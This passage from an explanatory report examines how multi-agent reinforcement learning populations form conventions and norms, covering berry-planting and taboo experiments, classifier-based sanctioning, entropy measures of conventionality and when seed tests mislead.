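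t < [F(1) − F(1 − δ)] / F(δ).

Suppose F(m) = m³ and the agent converts 5% of the field. The loss is 1 − 0.95³ = 0.143, while the gain is 0.000125t. To benefit, the agent would have to value its favourite berries more than 1,000 times as highly as the common ones, and in most of the experiments it valued them twice as highly. So a field of any single colour is an equilibrium. The calculation assumes the agent eats the same share of both colours. An agent that guarded a private patch and ate everything in it would do somewhat better.

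The trained agents behaved as the proof predicts. In a field that started all yellow, four groups with different favourites soon learned to leave its colour unchanged, and they reached the maximum harvest without planting or zapping. Even when all the agents preferred red, they made little effort to replace the yellow. A red field would have earned every agent twice as much per berry, but no agent could create one alone.

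### Why populations seldom get there

Reaching a uniform field from a mixed one is much harder. Research on collective action describes two obstacles, the start-up problem and the free-rider problem. The start-up problem is that an agent that plants red early on may be wasting its time, since others may plant blue over it. Köster and colleagues found the lowest rewards when four equal groups with different favourites began in a field of five colours. The free-rider problem comes later, when most agents are contributing and each would rather eat while the others finish the work. Even when all the agents had the same favourite colour, they stopped planting it once it covered about 58% of the field. Past that point, an agent did better by eating than by planting another berry whose benefit it would share with everyone.

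A large group with the same taste can overcome the start-up problem, because its members are less likely to have their work undone. In experiments that varied the size of the largest group, agents planted very little of the most common colour below a certain size and much more above it. Some populations with a large group still never overcame the problem.

From these results, Köster and colleagues count at least 2K + 1 stable states in a game with K colours, which gives at least 11 with five colours. In one, the groups are in conflict and no colour covers much more than a fifth of the field. In five others, one colour covers about 58%. In the last five, one colour covers the whole field, but populations did not reach these states from most of the starting conditions in the study. The researchers regard all of these states as conventions, but that term seems too broad for the conflict state,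 in which each group plants what it likes and undoes the others' work.

Unlike the choice of colour, the 58% figure depends on how quickly berries ripen and how long planting takes, so a population that settled on blue should stop at about the same level as one that settled on red.

### Comparing the field with the agents' tastes

Köster and colleagues compare the mixture of colours that the agents produce with the mixture expected if every agent planted only its favourite colour. The population's degree of conventionality is the distance between the two mixtures.

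The expected mixture depends only on how many agents favour each colour, given the three conditions on a valid signature from the previous section and the assumption that all agents are equally able to pursue their favourites. In a population where 11 agents favour red and groups of 5, 4 and 4 favour three other colours, the predicted shares are 46%, 21%, 17% and 17%, with none for the fifth colour.

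The researchers leave the choice of distance open. A simple option is half the sum of the absolute differences in colour shares, which is 0 for identical mixtures and 1 for mixtures with no colour in common. By this measure, an all-red field would be 0.54 from the prediction for this population. A field that was 58% red, with the rest split equally among the other four colours, would be 0.23 from it.

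The researchers trained a population with these four groups for longer. At first, each group planted its favourite colour. Green and yellow survived for a while as secondary colours, until support for yellow collapsed. The blue group and later the yellow group learned to plant red, although red berries earned them only half as much as their favourites. Total planting also fell, probably because agents overwrote one another's work less often.

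The change in what the minority groups planted is better evidence of a convention than the spread of red. Red could have spread just because the largest group did most of the planting. But an agent that prefers blue has no reason to plant red unless enough others are doing so.

The seed test might have missed this, since Köster and colleagues report similar results with other seeds. If red wins every time because the largest group favours it, the runs have similar averages and the seed test doesn't detect a convention. A comparison with tastes can still detect one, because it uses a calculated alternative rather than one produced by another run.

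However, the comparison with tastes does not show why a population chose a particular colour. In an experiment with four equal groups, one colour was made brighter than the others and became dominant. If one group's favourite colour filled such a field because the agents' networks respond more strongly to bright objects, every new population with the same kind of network would probably make the same choice. The field would still be 0.75 from the prediction, which would indicate a strong convention, and most of the agents would be planting against their tastes.

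These populations had conventions, but the study gives little evidence that they had social norms in the stricter sense. Disabling the zapping beam made populations settle on a colour more thoroughly. If agents had been using the beam mainly to punish those who planted the wrong colour, removing it should have made populations settle less thoroughly.

In one set of runs, Köster and colleagues trained 12 networks and drew the 24 players in each episode at random from them, so agents that preferred red could be plentiful in one episode and scarce in the next. Each episode started with a fresh field, but the agents kept what they had learned in earlier ones. They could have earned more by adapting their choice of colour to the mix of players, but they did not learn to do so. Their conventions were habits that formed over the whole of training. If a researcher replays episodes with the same trained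 agents, the same colour is therefore likely to keep winning, even with new seeds, and the choice will look as if the environment forced it. A seed test has to repeat the training in each run.

### Learning to enforce a taboo

Agents in Allelopathic Harvest choose the colour themselves but have no rule to enforce. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead fixed the rules in advance and studied how agents learned to enforce and obey them.

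In one experiment, eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12, collect berries of 24 colours. Each berry is worth 4 points, but the pink one is poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it an agent starts to get only 1 point per berry. Agents can fire a punishing beam that takes 20 points from the agent that fires it and 35 from the agent it hits. An agent that eats a taboo berry is marked by a change of colour that the other agents can see but it cannot. Hitting a marked agent earns 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

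The researchers compared three conditions:

| Condition | Consequences of eating the poisonous berry | Consequences of eating the chosen harmless berry | What agents learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No taboo | Delayed poisoning | None | They did not learn to avoid the poison |
| Taboo on the poisonous berry | Delayed poisoning and risk of punishment | None | To avoid the poison |
| Added taboo on a harmless berry | Delayed poisoning and risk of punishment | Risk of punishment | To avoid both, and to avoid the poison more reliably |

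The results would be ambiguous without the no-taboo condition. When the poisonous berry is taboo, an agent could be avoiding either the poison or the punishment, and its behaviour does not show which. The no-taboo condition keeps the poison but removes the incentive to punish. The time agents spent poisoned did not fall during training in that condition, but it fell quickly in both conditions with a taboo, so punishment must have made the difference.

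This result complicates the idea of forced behaviour. Avoiding the poisonous berry, like avoiding the lava, is better for an agent whatever the others do. But the lava hurts at once, whereas the poison acts 100 steps later, after the agent has eaten many other berries, and the agents never learned to connect the berry with the harm. Punishment follows much sooner, so it is easier to learn from. A researcher who looked only at the payoffs would have wrongly concluded that the environment was enough to make these agents avoid the berry.

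Eating the harmless berry has no bad effect apart from punishment, so agents that avoid it can't be responding to poison.

To find out what individual agents had learned, the researchers placed them one at a time in an empty room with a single object and measured how long they took to approach it, up to 30 steps. Agents that had trained with a taboo on the poisonous berry avoided it. Agents that had also trained with a taboo on the harmless berry avoided both, even though no other agent was there to punish them.

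An agent that learned a behaviour around others may keep it when alone, so behaving the same way alone does not show that the behaviour is independent of others. The no-taboo condition is more informative because its agents never had a reason to punish anyone during training.

Köster and colleagues call the taboo on the harmless berry a "silly rule". Populations with this extra taboo earned more in the middle of training, even though the group loses 20 points each time an agent punishes a marked agent. The researchers trained 15 populations under each set of taboos and 5 with none, and divided the training into ten periods. Total reward was higher with the extra taboo in the fourth period (t(28) = 3.94, p = 0.0005), the fifth (t(28) = 3.26, p = 0.003) and the sixth (t(28) = 2.43, p = 0.022). The differences in the fourth and fifth periods remained significant after correction for ten comparisons.

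Their explanation is that the extra taboo gives agents more practice at punishing. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry that agent ate. As agents get better at this, they punish more quickly and reliably, which helps others learn which berries to avoid. The order of events fits this explanation, since punishment of marked agents first became more frequent, then declined as agents ate fewer taboo berries.

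Differences between the runs provide some further support. Among populations with only the taboo on poison, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the next fifth (r = −0.79, p = 0.0004). Among populations that also had the extra taboo, the correlation was weaker and could be due to chance (r = −0.39, p = 0.15). Each population was one data point.

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, shows why it is useful to plot the runs separately. Some populations with one taboo learned to punish accurately but later relapsed into punishing agents that had broken no rule, and the group lost 55 points each time. No population with two taboos relapsed. In tests of other settings, the benefit of the extra taboo tended to be larger with more agents,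 more kinds of berry or a longer delay before the poison took effect, although it did not increase steadily with any of them.

A seed test would do little to identify the taboos as norms, because the designers chose which berries were taboo, and populations with the same taboos learned to avoid the same berries. This agreement might suggest that the environment forced the behaviour, and the environment does play a large part, since it marks offenders and rewards agents for punishing them. The punishment is somewhere between a fine that the programmer writes into the environment's rules and a sanction that the agents maintain themselves. Comparing conditions with and without the taboo shows the effect of punishment, which comparing seeds would not.

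### Learning what to punish

Vinitsky and colleagues, whose study first appeared in 2021 and was published in final form in 2023, let the agents determine the content of the rules as well. They gave each agent a classifier, which is a neural network that sorts what the agent sees into behaviour the group would punish and behaviour it would not. The full design is called the Classifier Norm Model, and it works as follows:

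1. Whenever an agent is close enough to zap another and its beam is ready, the simulation records whether it fires. Firing counts as disapproval, and holding fire counts as approval.
2. All agents have access to these records, including those of encounters they did not see.
3. Each agent trains its classifier to predict disapproval from what the agent with the beam could see just beforehand.
4. An agent that zaps another gets a small bonus if its classifier predicted disapproval, and a penalty twice as large if it predicted approval.

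In Allelopathic Harvest, the bonus is 0.2 and the penalty 0.4, compared with a reward of 1 or 2 for a berry. None of these steps specifies which behaviour agents should punish. At the start of training, agents zap one another roughly at random. If they zap one kind of agent slightly more often than others, the classifiers learn the pattern, and the bonus encourages all the agents to repeat it. The researchers call this a bandwagon effect.

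Classifiers need visible cues. In this version of the game, agents take on the colour of the berry they last planted and often turn grey after eating, so a grey agent is likely to be a free-rider. The 16 agents can plant red, green or blue berries. Half prefer red and half prefer green, so none prefers blue.

The researchers also used a game called Clean Up with Startup Problem, in which agents eat apples and can clean up two types of pollution. Apples grow well only if the population concentrates on cleaning one type, so the agents have to agree on a type and enough of them have to clean it.

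Agents with the Classifier Norm Model did better on average than agents without it, across 20 seeds in Allelopathic Harvest and 10 in Clean Up. In Allelopathic Harvest, the average share of the most common colour rose above 50%, and rewards rose too, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment. But the results varied greatly between runs, and some populations settled on blue, the colour that no agent preferred. Vinitsky and colleagues explain that if agents happen to plant blue early on and to punish free-riders, the classifiers learn to label planting blue as approved, and the population can stabilise on that colour.

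If agents eat all the berries as they ripen and share them equally, the growth rule given earlier implies a total reward per step of 0.37 for an all-blue field, 0.55 for an all-red field and 0.16 for an even mixture of the three colours. The all-red field yields more than the all-blue one because half of the agents get 2 for each red berry. Agreeing on blue is therefore much better than not agreeing on a colour, but an all-red field would be better for half the population and no worse for the rest.

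The blue runs are the clearest evidence in the three studies that a population's own history can determine its behaviour. The growth rule is the same for all three colours, the map is the same in every run, and the agents' tastes favour the other colours. Blue may be easier for the networks to detect, but that can't fully explain these runs, because blue would be equally easy to detect in the runs that settled on other colours.

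This evidence is slightly weaker because each seed also set how fast the agents learned and how strongly the training encouraged them to vary their actions, both over a tenfold range. Differences between runs may therefore partly reflect these settings. The settings could easily affect whether a population settles on any colour, but they are less likely to explain a split between red and green, since equal numbers of agents favour each.

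### Checking that deviators are punished

Runs with different random seeds may settle on different behaviours, but this doesn't show that punishment keeps each population where it is. Nor does the amount of zapping, because agents also zap one another to compete for food. With the Classifier Norm Model, agents earned more in both Allelopathic Harvest and Clean Up, while the total number of zaps stayed about the same in the first game and rose in the second. The improvement must therefore have come from a change in how agents used the beam.

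Vinitsky and colleagues therefore tested whether agents that deviated were more likely to be hit. They used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of being hit for agents of each colour:

P(hit | colour) = P(colour | hit) × P(hit) / P(colour).

As a made-up example, suppose grey agents are 20% of the population but receive 50% of the hits. A grey agent is then 2.5 times as likely to be hit as the average agent.

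The researchers compared grey agents with agents of the dominant colour to see whether free-riding attracts punishment, then compared agents of the second most common colour with the dominant group to see whether planting the wrong colour does. They found that the Classifier Norm Model strengthened the incentive to keep to the established colour, because agents that deviated received more disapproval.

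Together, the two kinds of evidence nearly meet this report's definition of a social norm. The blue runs show that the environment and the agents' tastes do not determine the colour, and the pattern of punishment shows that agents who deviate from it are punished more. The second finding is a correlation, so it does not show what would happen to the colour if punishment stopped.

The norms also depended on stopping the classifiers from learning after a fixed period, which was 50 million steps in Clean Up. When the classifiers kept learning, rewards in that game rose sharply and then fell. One possible reason is that once a forbidden behaviour has almost disappeared, a classifier gets no more examples of it and stops recognising it as something the group disapproves of. Vinitsky and colleagues could not establish whether this was the cause. In another test, training each classifier only on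 the sanctions its own agent had observed worked better than having no classifier bonus, but not as well as sharing all the records.

### What the designers built in

In all three studies, the designers supplied part of what might otherwise look like the agents' achievement.

| What the agents had to learn | What the designers built in | What was left to emerge |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour to plant | Tastes, the growth rule and a visible sign of what each agent last planted | Whether agents agree on a colour, and which one |
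| How to enforce a taboo | The taboo berries, the mark on offenders and the reward for punishing them | The skills of punishing offenders and avoiding taboo berries |
| What to punish | The wish to punish in line with the group, shared records of sanctions and visible signs of behaviour | Which behaviour the group punishes, and which colour or type of pollution it settles on |

The designers also adjusted the games to get the behaviour they wanted to study. Köster and colleagues chose the growth rule so that agents would discover the benefit of replanting and be drawn towards one colour. Vinitsky and colleagues made agents less likely to turn grey as the field became more uniform, because agents had been rapidly recolouring berries just to avoid being mistaken for free-riders. These adjustments are reasonable in a study of how norms can form, but the results are weak evidence of how often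 norms would form without them.

Populations can settle on the same behaviour even when the environment allows several. In a blog post about the silly-rules study, Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) mention earlier work in which agents had to keep a river clean. The agents could have divided the river into territories, among other solutions, but they learned to take turns, as human players did.

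Later work has varied what the designers supply. *Altared Environments* returns to Allelopathic Harvest and adds an "altar", a visible object that shows agents which behaviour the rules classify as wrong. Agents with an altar cooperated better than agents whose rules were hidden, and both did better than agents with no rules. This suggests that part of the difficulty is finding out what the rules are. But as with the taboo on berries, if the altar shows the same rules in every run, agreement between runs on what to punish is not evidence of a convention.

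Two studies from 2026 take up the same questions with agents that can draw on knowledge from earlier training. *NormGym* gives an established community a hidden norm, such as queueing in a zigzag, and a newcomer has to infer it from what others do and what they punish. *Behavior is Not Enough* addresses the problem that different social processes can produce populations that look the same. It removes one process at a time from societies of language-model agents, first the agents' ability to learn from one another's behaviour and then their ability to choose partners by reputation. The no-taboo condition in the berry experiment similarly removes the incentive to punish while leaving the poison in place.

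## Can a behaviour be partly forced and partly conventional?

In the fields of coloured berries, more than one colour could have taken over, but the colours did not have equal chances. If the largest group of agents prefers red, red may take over in nearly every run, even though a blue field would also last if one formed. By Lewis's definition, the red field either is a convention or isn't, but O'Connor argues in *Measuring Conventionality* that conventionality varies by degree.

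She compares the side of the road people drive on with the word "fork". Both could have been otherwise. But there are only two sides to drive on, so a second country choosing independently would have about an even chance of matching the first, whereas a second language would almost certainly have a different word.

Payoffs matter as well as the number of options. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert pointed out that Lewis's conditions for a convention can hold even when one equilibrium is far better than the other. If one option had a payoff of 100 and the other 1, the payoffs rather than chance would explain why a population chose the better one. Lewis answered that the worse option was not a real alternative, because people could not have common knowledge that others would follow something so poor. O'Connor imagines a series of games in which the better option's payoff ranges from 1 to 100.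 She sees no good reason to pick a point in that series where the behaviour stops being a convention, and prefers to say that conventions become less arbitrary as that payoff rises.

### How payoffs change the odds

Her model is a coordination game with two options, A and B. Two agents who both choose A get 1 each, two who both choose B get x each, and two who choose differently get nothing. If a share p of the population plays A, an agent earns p on average by playing A and x(1 − p) by playing B. O'Connor assumes that agents imitate those who do well. She represents this with the replicator dynamics, an equation in which an option spreads when it earns more than the population's average. For this game,

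rate of change of p = p(1 − p) × [p − x(1 − p)].

The part outside the square brackets is never negative, so A spreads when the bracket is positive, which happens when p is above x / (1 + x).

With x = 1, the dividing point is one half, as on the original wide bridge. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to it, so A and B each have a basin of 50%. With x = 50, the dividing point is 50/51, and the basins are about 2% for A and 98% for B. Everyone playing A is still an equilibrium, because an agent that switches alone earns nothing. But it is fragile, because in a population of 100, two agents switching to B are enough to make the rest switch too.

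The wide bridge can have a milder bias of the same kind. Suppose the agents' bodies let them pass more quickly when both keep right, so that they get 12 each instead of 10 (these numbers are invented too). If a share p of the agents keep left, an agent still gets 6 + 4p for keeping left, but now gets 12 − 6p for keeping right. Keeping left is better only when p is above 0.6, so its basin covers 40% of the possible starting shares.

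The share of runs that end on the left also depends on where they start, so it need not be 40%. O'Connor treats the size of a basin as a probability only when we know little about where populations start, which amounts to assuming that every starting share is equally likely. Simulations rarely start that way. If 24 agents each toss a coin to choose their first side, the share on the left is usually close to one half, and 15 or more agents start there in only 15% of runs. If each population then moves steadily towards the side with the higher payoff, the left wins 15% of the time. In the game with x = 50, all 24 agents would have to start on A for A to win, and the chance of that is about 1 in 17 million.

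O'Connor allows some starting states to count more than others. For example, if a nation developing a driving convention has many immigrants from a country that drives on the right, a researcher can give more weight to starting states in which most people keep right. The measure requires a probability for each outcome, and basins of attraction are only one way to get it.

### Measuring how far it could have been otherwise

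To turn the probabilities into one number, O'Connor uses Shannon entropy, a quantity from information theory. An outcome with probability P carries −log₂ P bits of information. A certain outcome carries none, and an unlikely one carries a lot because it is surprising. Entropy is the average over all the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

H = −Σ Pᵢ log₂ Pᵢ.

When two outcomes are equally likely, each carries 1 bit, so the average is H = 1 bit. If the split is 98 to 2, the common outcome carries 0.029 bits and the rare one 5.64 bits, so the average is H = 0.98 × 0.029 + 0.02 × 5.64 = 0.14 bits.

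| Probabilities of the outcomes | Entropy |
|---|---|
| One certain outcome | 0 bits |
| 98% and 2% | 0.14 bits |
| 85% and 15% | 0.61 bits |
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit |
| Five outcomes at 20% each | 2.32 bits |

Entropy rises when there are more possible outcomes and when their probabilities are more equal, and it has no upper limit. A field of berries that turned red in every run would have an entropy of 0 bits, even if most agents preferred other colours, which would make the field highly conventional by Köster and colleagues' measure.

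On her account, a behaviour is entirely non-conventional only at exactly 0 bits, and she concludes that almost everything is at least a little conventional. In simulations, this classes too much behaviour as conventional unless the researcher is careful about which outcomes to count. Suppose that in 1 out of every 100 runs of the lava world, the agents never discover the bridge and stay on their own side. The entropy is 0.08 bits, but staying put isn't a convention, because any agent that found the bridge would do better by using it, whatever the others did.

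Agents who never meet cause a larger error. Each forms its own habit, so, apart from ties, the majority is on the left in about half of the runs and on the right in the other half. A researcher who recorded only the majority side would calculate an entropy of about 1 bit for a population with no convention. Entropy is therefore meaningful only if the runs pass the seed test's convergence check and the agents would keep to each outcome because others do.

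### Estimating entropy from a set of runs

The probabilities can come directly from repeated simulations. In O'Connor's example, ten agents play her game with x = 10, and 6% of 10,000 runs end at A and 94% at B. The result is 0.33 bits. Of the 20 invented runs on the original wide bridge, 11 settled on the left and 9 on the right, which gives an estimate of 0.993 bits.

Estimates like this are too low on average. Two runs of an evenly balanced convention agree half the time, which gives an estimate of 0 bits, and differ half the time, which gives 1 bit. The average estimate is therefore 0.5 bits, although the true value is 1. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022) explain why in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*. Entropy is a concave function of the probabilities (its graph bends downwards), so chance errors in the estimated probabilities lower the entropy estimate on average.

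A standard correction, named after Miller and Madow, adds (K − 1) / 2N to the estimate, where K is the number of possible outcomes and N is the number of runs. This formula is for natural logarithms, so we divide by ln 2 to get bits, as *Complexity in animal communication* (2013) does. With 20 runs, the correction is 1 / (40 × 0.693) = 0.036 bits for two outcomes and 4 / (40 × 0.693) = 0.144 bits for five. So without the correction, 20 runs of a behaviour with five equally likely outcomes will give about 2.18 bits on average instead of 2.32.

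The correction is only right on average. It raises the estimate for the wide bridge from 0.993 to 1.029 bits, which is above the 1-bit maximum for two outcomes. It also requires the researcher to know K, and a small set of runs may miss some possible outcomes. But ignoring the bias can make effects look larger than they are. When Arora and colleagues repeated two published studies of language using better estimators, the effects in both were smaller than first reported, although most remained statistically significant.

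Small samples are most troublesome when every run produces the same behaviour. The estimated entropy is then 0 bits, which O'Connor reserves for behaviours that aren't conventional at all. But 20 identical runs can't rule out an alternative with a 14% chance of appearing in each run, and the true entropy would then be 0.58 bits.

### The answer depends on the description

A more basic difficulty, which O'Connor herself discusses, is that the score depends on how the researcher describes the behaviour, and more than one description can be correct. In the original version of the wide bridge, "uses the bridge" describes what happens in every run, so the behaviour scores 0 bits. If the researcher records "uses the bridge, keeping left" and "uses the bridge, keeping right" as separate outcomes, the same runs score 1 bit.

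In this case, the two scores can be added, because the entropy of a combined behaviour is the entropy of its first part plus the average entropy of the second part once the first is fixed. The route contributes 0 bits and the side contributes 1. So it makes sense to call this behaviour partly forced and partly conventional, since the lava determines the route and the population's history determines the side. In the version where keeping right has a payoff of 12, the choice of side is partly forced in a looser sense. The payoffs make one side more likely without ruling out the other, so the choice can't be split into a forced part and a free part.

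Some cases are less clear-cut. O'Connor imagines two friends who meet every week to watch one of their two favourite films, *Moonstruck* or *Raising Arizona*. If they are equally likely to watch either, the choice has an entropy of 1 bit. If we add a 2% chance that they sit and talk instead, and split the rest equally between the films, the entropy rises to 1.12 bits. Adding more unlikely options would raise it further.

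Behaviours that vary along a scale are even harder to measure, because the result depends on how finely the scale is divided. Suppose that runs settle anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, as they might when agents choose how much to take from a common store. Sorting the runs into two equal ranges gives 1 bit, and sorting them into ten gives 3.32 bits. With fine enough ranges, 20 runs will all count as different, even if the differences are too small to matter.

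O'Connor accepts that this problem has no final solution, but argues that the description should suit what the researcher is trying to explain. A researcher might want an idealised model to study how conventional the division of labour between men and women would be without other constraints, but records of actual practice to study food preparation in societies that farm with ploughs. By the same reasoning, a designer who wants to know why agents avoid the lava should record the route, and one who wants to know whether agents from different runs will collide should record the side.

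This reply is reasonable, but it makes a score in bits meaningless without the list of outcomes behind it. It also lets a researcher look at the runs first and then choose whichever description makes the behaviour look more conventional. Fixing the list before the runs begin prevents this. Scores from different simulations can be compared only if the simulations use the same list.

O'Connor's analysis of the division of labour shows how much the choice matters. She uses data from the anthropologists Murdock and Provost, who recorded which sex performed each of 50 activities in 185 cultures. Only men hunted large aquatic animals, so that task scores 0 bits. Spinning was mostly women's work and scores 0.52, which corresponds to a split of about 88 to 12. Making leather goods scores 0.99, because it was men's work in almost as many cultures as it was women's work. She got these figures by leaving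 out tasks that both sexes performed in many cultures and combining "exclusively" with "predominantly". She acknowledges that there are other ways to do the analysis.

She also models a household in which two partners do best if they take different jobs. The score is 1 bit when neither way of dividing the jobs has an advantage, and falls to 0.47 and then 0.24 as the advantage of one way grows. Some of the agreement in the survey may be due to contact between cultures. The model excludes contact, but it is very simple.

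### Likely for what reason?

Graded accounts can also confuse how likely a convention is with what makes it likely, as Gasparri argues in *Inherent and probabilistic naturalness* (2023). How much reward a behaviour brings, how well it survives when some agents deviate, and how well it suits the agents' dispositions are all properties of the behaviour. Likelihood is a property of an event, the population's adoption of the behaviour as a convention. Those properties of the behaviour can make its adoption likely, but the likelihood of adoption can't cause them. For example, small children raise their arms to ask someone to pick them up, and the gesture was likely to become a signal because it suits the human body.

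Gasparri therefore separates "probabilistic naturalness", which is only the likelihood that a behaviour is adopted, from "inherent naturalness", which concerns the properties of the behaviour itself. A behaviour can be high in one and low in the other. For example, if a language has already used up its short words, a common new object will probably get a long name, although a short one would be more convenient.

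Two versions of the wide bridge could each have 98% of runs end on the right, and so score 0.14 bits, for different reasons. In the first, keeping right has a much higher payoff than keeping left. In the second, the payoffs are equal, but nearly all the agents start on the right. The researcher can tell the versions apart by starting some runs with most of the agents on the left. Those populations will usually move to the right in the first version, unless almost everyone starts on the left, but will stay on the left in the second.

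Gasparri's criticism does not invalidate O'Connor's calculations. O'Connor also distinguishes payoff, likelihood and stability, following the philosophers Simons and Zollman, and she chooses to measure likelihood because it best tracks whether a convention could have been otherwise. But the criticism does show that a low score doesn't explain why the outcome was so predictable. A researcher who finds 0.14 bits still has to discover whether the payoffs, the starting states or something else was responsible.

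In one of Gasparri's examples, a population that lives where clay is plentiful is more likely to develop rituals with clay objects than one where clay is scarce, even if other materials would have served equally well. The abundance of clay makes this convention more likely but does not force it.

### When the layout affects how widely agents agree

An environment can also influence conventions without favouring any particular behaviour. The philosophers Michael Cohen and Matteo Colombo explore this possibility in *Paths to Diversity*, which simulates 500 agents who conform to what they see. Each agent's behaviour is a number between 0 and 1, which could stand for the share of its income that it wants to give to charity. Each also has a fixed preference of its own, drawn at random from the same range. At every step, an agent does the following:

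1. It looks ahead through a narrow cone of 10 degrees, which ends at the nearest barrier or after 40 units.
2. It averages the behaviour of the n agents in view, counting itself.
3. It adopts a new behaviour equal to (1 − 1/n) × the average + (1/n) × its own preference.
4. It moves forward, or turns in a random direction if something blocks its way.

For example, if an agent in a group of four prefers to give 0.1 and sees an average of 0.5, it will next give 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.4. An agent that faces a wall sees only itself and immediately returns to its own preference.

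Cohen and Colombo ran the simulation 50 times in each of four layouts, for 50 steps each time. Behaviour stabilised after about 10 steps.

| Layout | Squares open to agents | Behaviour at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Empty space | 3,721 | All agents close to 0.5 |
| Regular grid of streets | 1,957 | Most agents close to 0.5, with a few at every other value |
| Grid with two main streets and four enclosed quarters | 1,685 | More spread out |
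| Irregular, with barriers placed at random | About 2,791 | Most spread out |

Crowding does not explain why agents differed more in the irregular layout than in the regular grid, because the irregular layout was less crowded. Enlarging the grid's blocks until agents outnumbered open squares made behaviour more uniform, whereas adding barriers to the irregular layout made it more varied. The difference between the layouts remained when agents changed their behaviour by only a tenth as much at each step, although extreme behaviour became rarer in both.

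These results support Cohen and Colombo's conclusion that regular grids favour a single descriptive norm better than their conclusion that irregular layouts favour several. They measure diversity by the standard deviation of behaviour within a run, which starts at about 0.29. This shows how much agents differ, but not whether they form groups with different norms. In all four layouts, the final distribution has a single peak at 0.5. Some agents in the irregular layout may have belonged to local groups with their own norms, but others were probably just facing a wall and following their own tastes. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know whether agents near one another behaved alike.

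The shared behaviour is not a convention in this report's sense either, because no alternative to it could have lasted. Suppose every agent began at 0.7 and could see 40 agents, including itself. The average at the next step would be (39/40) × 0.7 + (1/40) × 0.5 = 0.695, and it would keep drifting towards 0.5, the average of the agents' own preferences. Agents in the empty space match one another because they conform, but their average preference determines the value they settle on. A seed test would give nearly the same average in every run, and the entropy would be close to 0 bits, even though nothing in the layout favours 0.5.

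This may be specific to agents that copy the average. If half of a population is at each end of a scale, the average is in the middle, where nobody is. Denton, Feldman and Johannemann (2026), in *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions*, instead define conformity as a preference for clusters of common behaviour. Their model fits data on human decisions better than averaging models under many conditions, and it often leads to different population outcomes, such as faster shifts towards the ends of the scale. The Santa Fe Institute's *New study offers insights into how populations conform* describes simulations in which conformity often produced clusters that were not necessarily at the average. Agents that copied clusters might well form several norms in Cohen and Colombo's irregular layout, but their simulation does not test this.

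Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) give clearer evidence in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* that the pattern of contact affects the number of conventions. They connected 16 language-model agents in eight different networks, with three neighbours for each agent. Pairs of neighbours tried to choose the same letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. The letters were equally good, and the model showed no significant preference among them in a check of 2,000 first choices.

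Across 432 runs, more letters stayed in use in networks with tight local clusters or long paths between agents than in networks with short paths and little clustering. The count includes any letter that appeared in the last 50 rounds, so occasional stray choices may inflate it. But neighbours in the clustered networks matched in about 90% of their final meetings, which would be very unlikely if they were choosing independently. The network affected how many letters stayed in use, although all ten worked equally well.

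The lava world can contain both kinds of influence at once. Suppose a wall divides the plain into two halves, each with its own bridge, so that agents in one half never meet agents in the other. The lava still determines the route in both halves. The wall allows two conventions to exist in the same run, but doesn't favour left or right. If left and right are equally likely at each bridge, the two conventions will match in half of the runs.

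Removing one obstacle at a time separates these influences. Without the wall, a population will tend to settle on a single side, which can still be either left or right. Without the lava, agents can cross anywhere and no longer need the bridges. While the wall is in place, the researcher has to average each half separately, because pooling the two can hide both conventions.

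## When does the seed test give the wrong answer?

In the seed test, a difference in behaviour between runs suggests a convention, and the same behaviour in every run suggests that the environment forced it. Either inference can be wrong. Sometimes every run settles on the same behaviour although another would also have lasted, and sometimes runs differ although no agent is following any other. Adding runs, even going from 20 to 200, rarely corrects these errors, because whatever caused them also affects the new runs.

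### Rare mistakes can bring every run to the same side

In the version of the wide bridge where two agents who both keep right get 12 each instead of 10, keeping left is better only when more than 60% of the agents do it. A population that already keeps left still has no reason to change. This invented example adds mistakes. At every step, each of 24 agents picks the side that would have done better against the whole population's last choices, except that 10% of the time it picks the other side by accident.

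A population that keeps left will continue to do so until at least 10 of its 24 members make mistakes on the same step, which has a chance of about 1 in 19,000 at each step. With 10 mistakes, only 14 members, or 58%, still keep left, so keeping right becomes the better choice. A population that keeps right will continue until at least 15 members make mistakes on the same step, which has a chance of about 1 in 1.9 billion at each step.

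| Chance that an agent errs | Average time before a population leaves the left | Average time before it leaves the right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 79 steps | 150,000 steps |
| 10% | 19,000 steps | 1.9 billion steps |
| 5% | 10 million steps | 39 trillion steps |

Over a long enough run, the population spends nearly all its time on the right, wherever it began. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) proves more generally that when mistakes are very rare, a population typically plays one equilibrium almost all of the time in the long run. Young called this equilibrium stochastically stable.

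*Nash equilibrium selection by convention* (Bokrantz, 2010) describes agents that know less than the ones on the bridge. Each consults a random sample of recent games and chooses the best reply to it. If nobody errs and each sample covers a small enough part of the record, the population settles permanently on an equilibrium determined by its early history. If agents can err, the early history stops mattering in the long run.

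The result of a seed test can depend on when the researcher stops the runs. Suppose the 24 agents toss coins for their first side, so that about 3 runs in 20 settle on the left, and then err 10% of the time. After 1,000 steps, each of those 3 populations has a 95% chance of still keeping left, and the researcher finds two conventions. After 100,000 steps, that chance is about 0.5%. All 20 populations now almost certainly keep right, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the environment forced them to. Longer runs guard against stopping too early, but here they remove the evidence that a population could settle on either side.

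In the long run, a population can settle on an option that doesn't have the highest payoff. Bokrantz works through a game in which two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stags and 2 each if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3. Hunting stags earns more than hunting hares only if more than two-thirds of the population hunts stags. A stag-hunting convention therefore ends if about a third of the hunters switch by mistake, while a hare-hunting convention ends only if about two-thirds do. In the long run, the population hunts hares, and each hunter gets 2 instead of 4.

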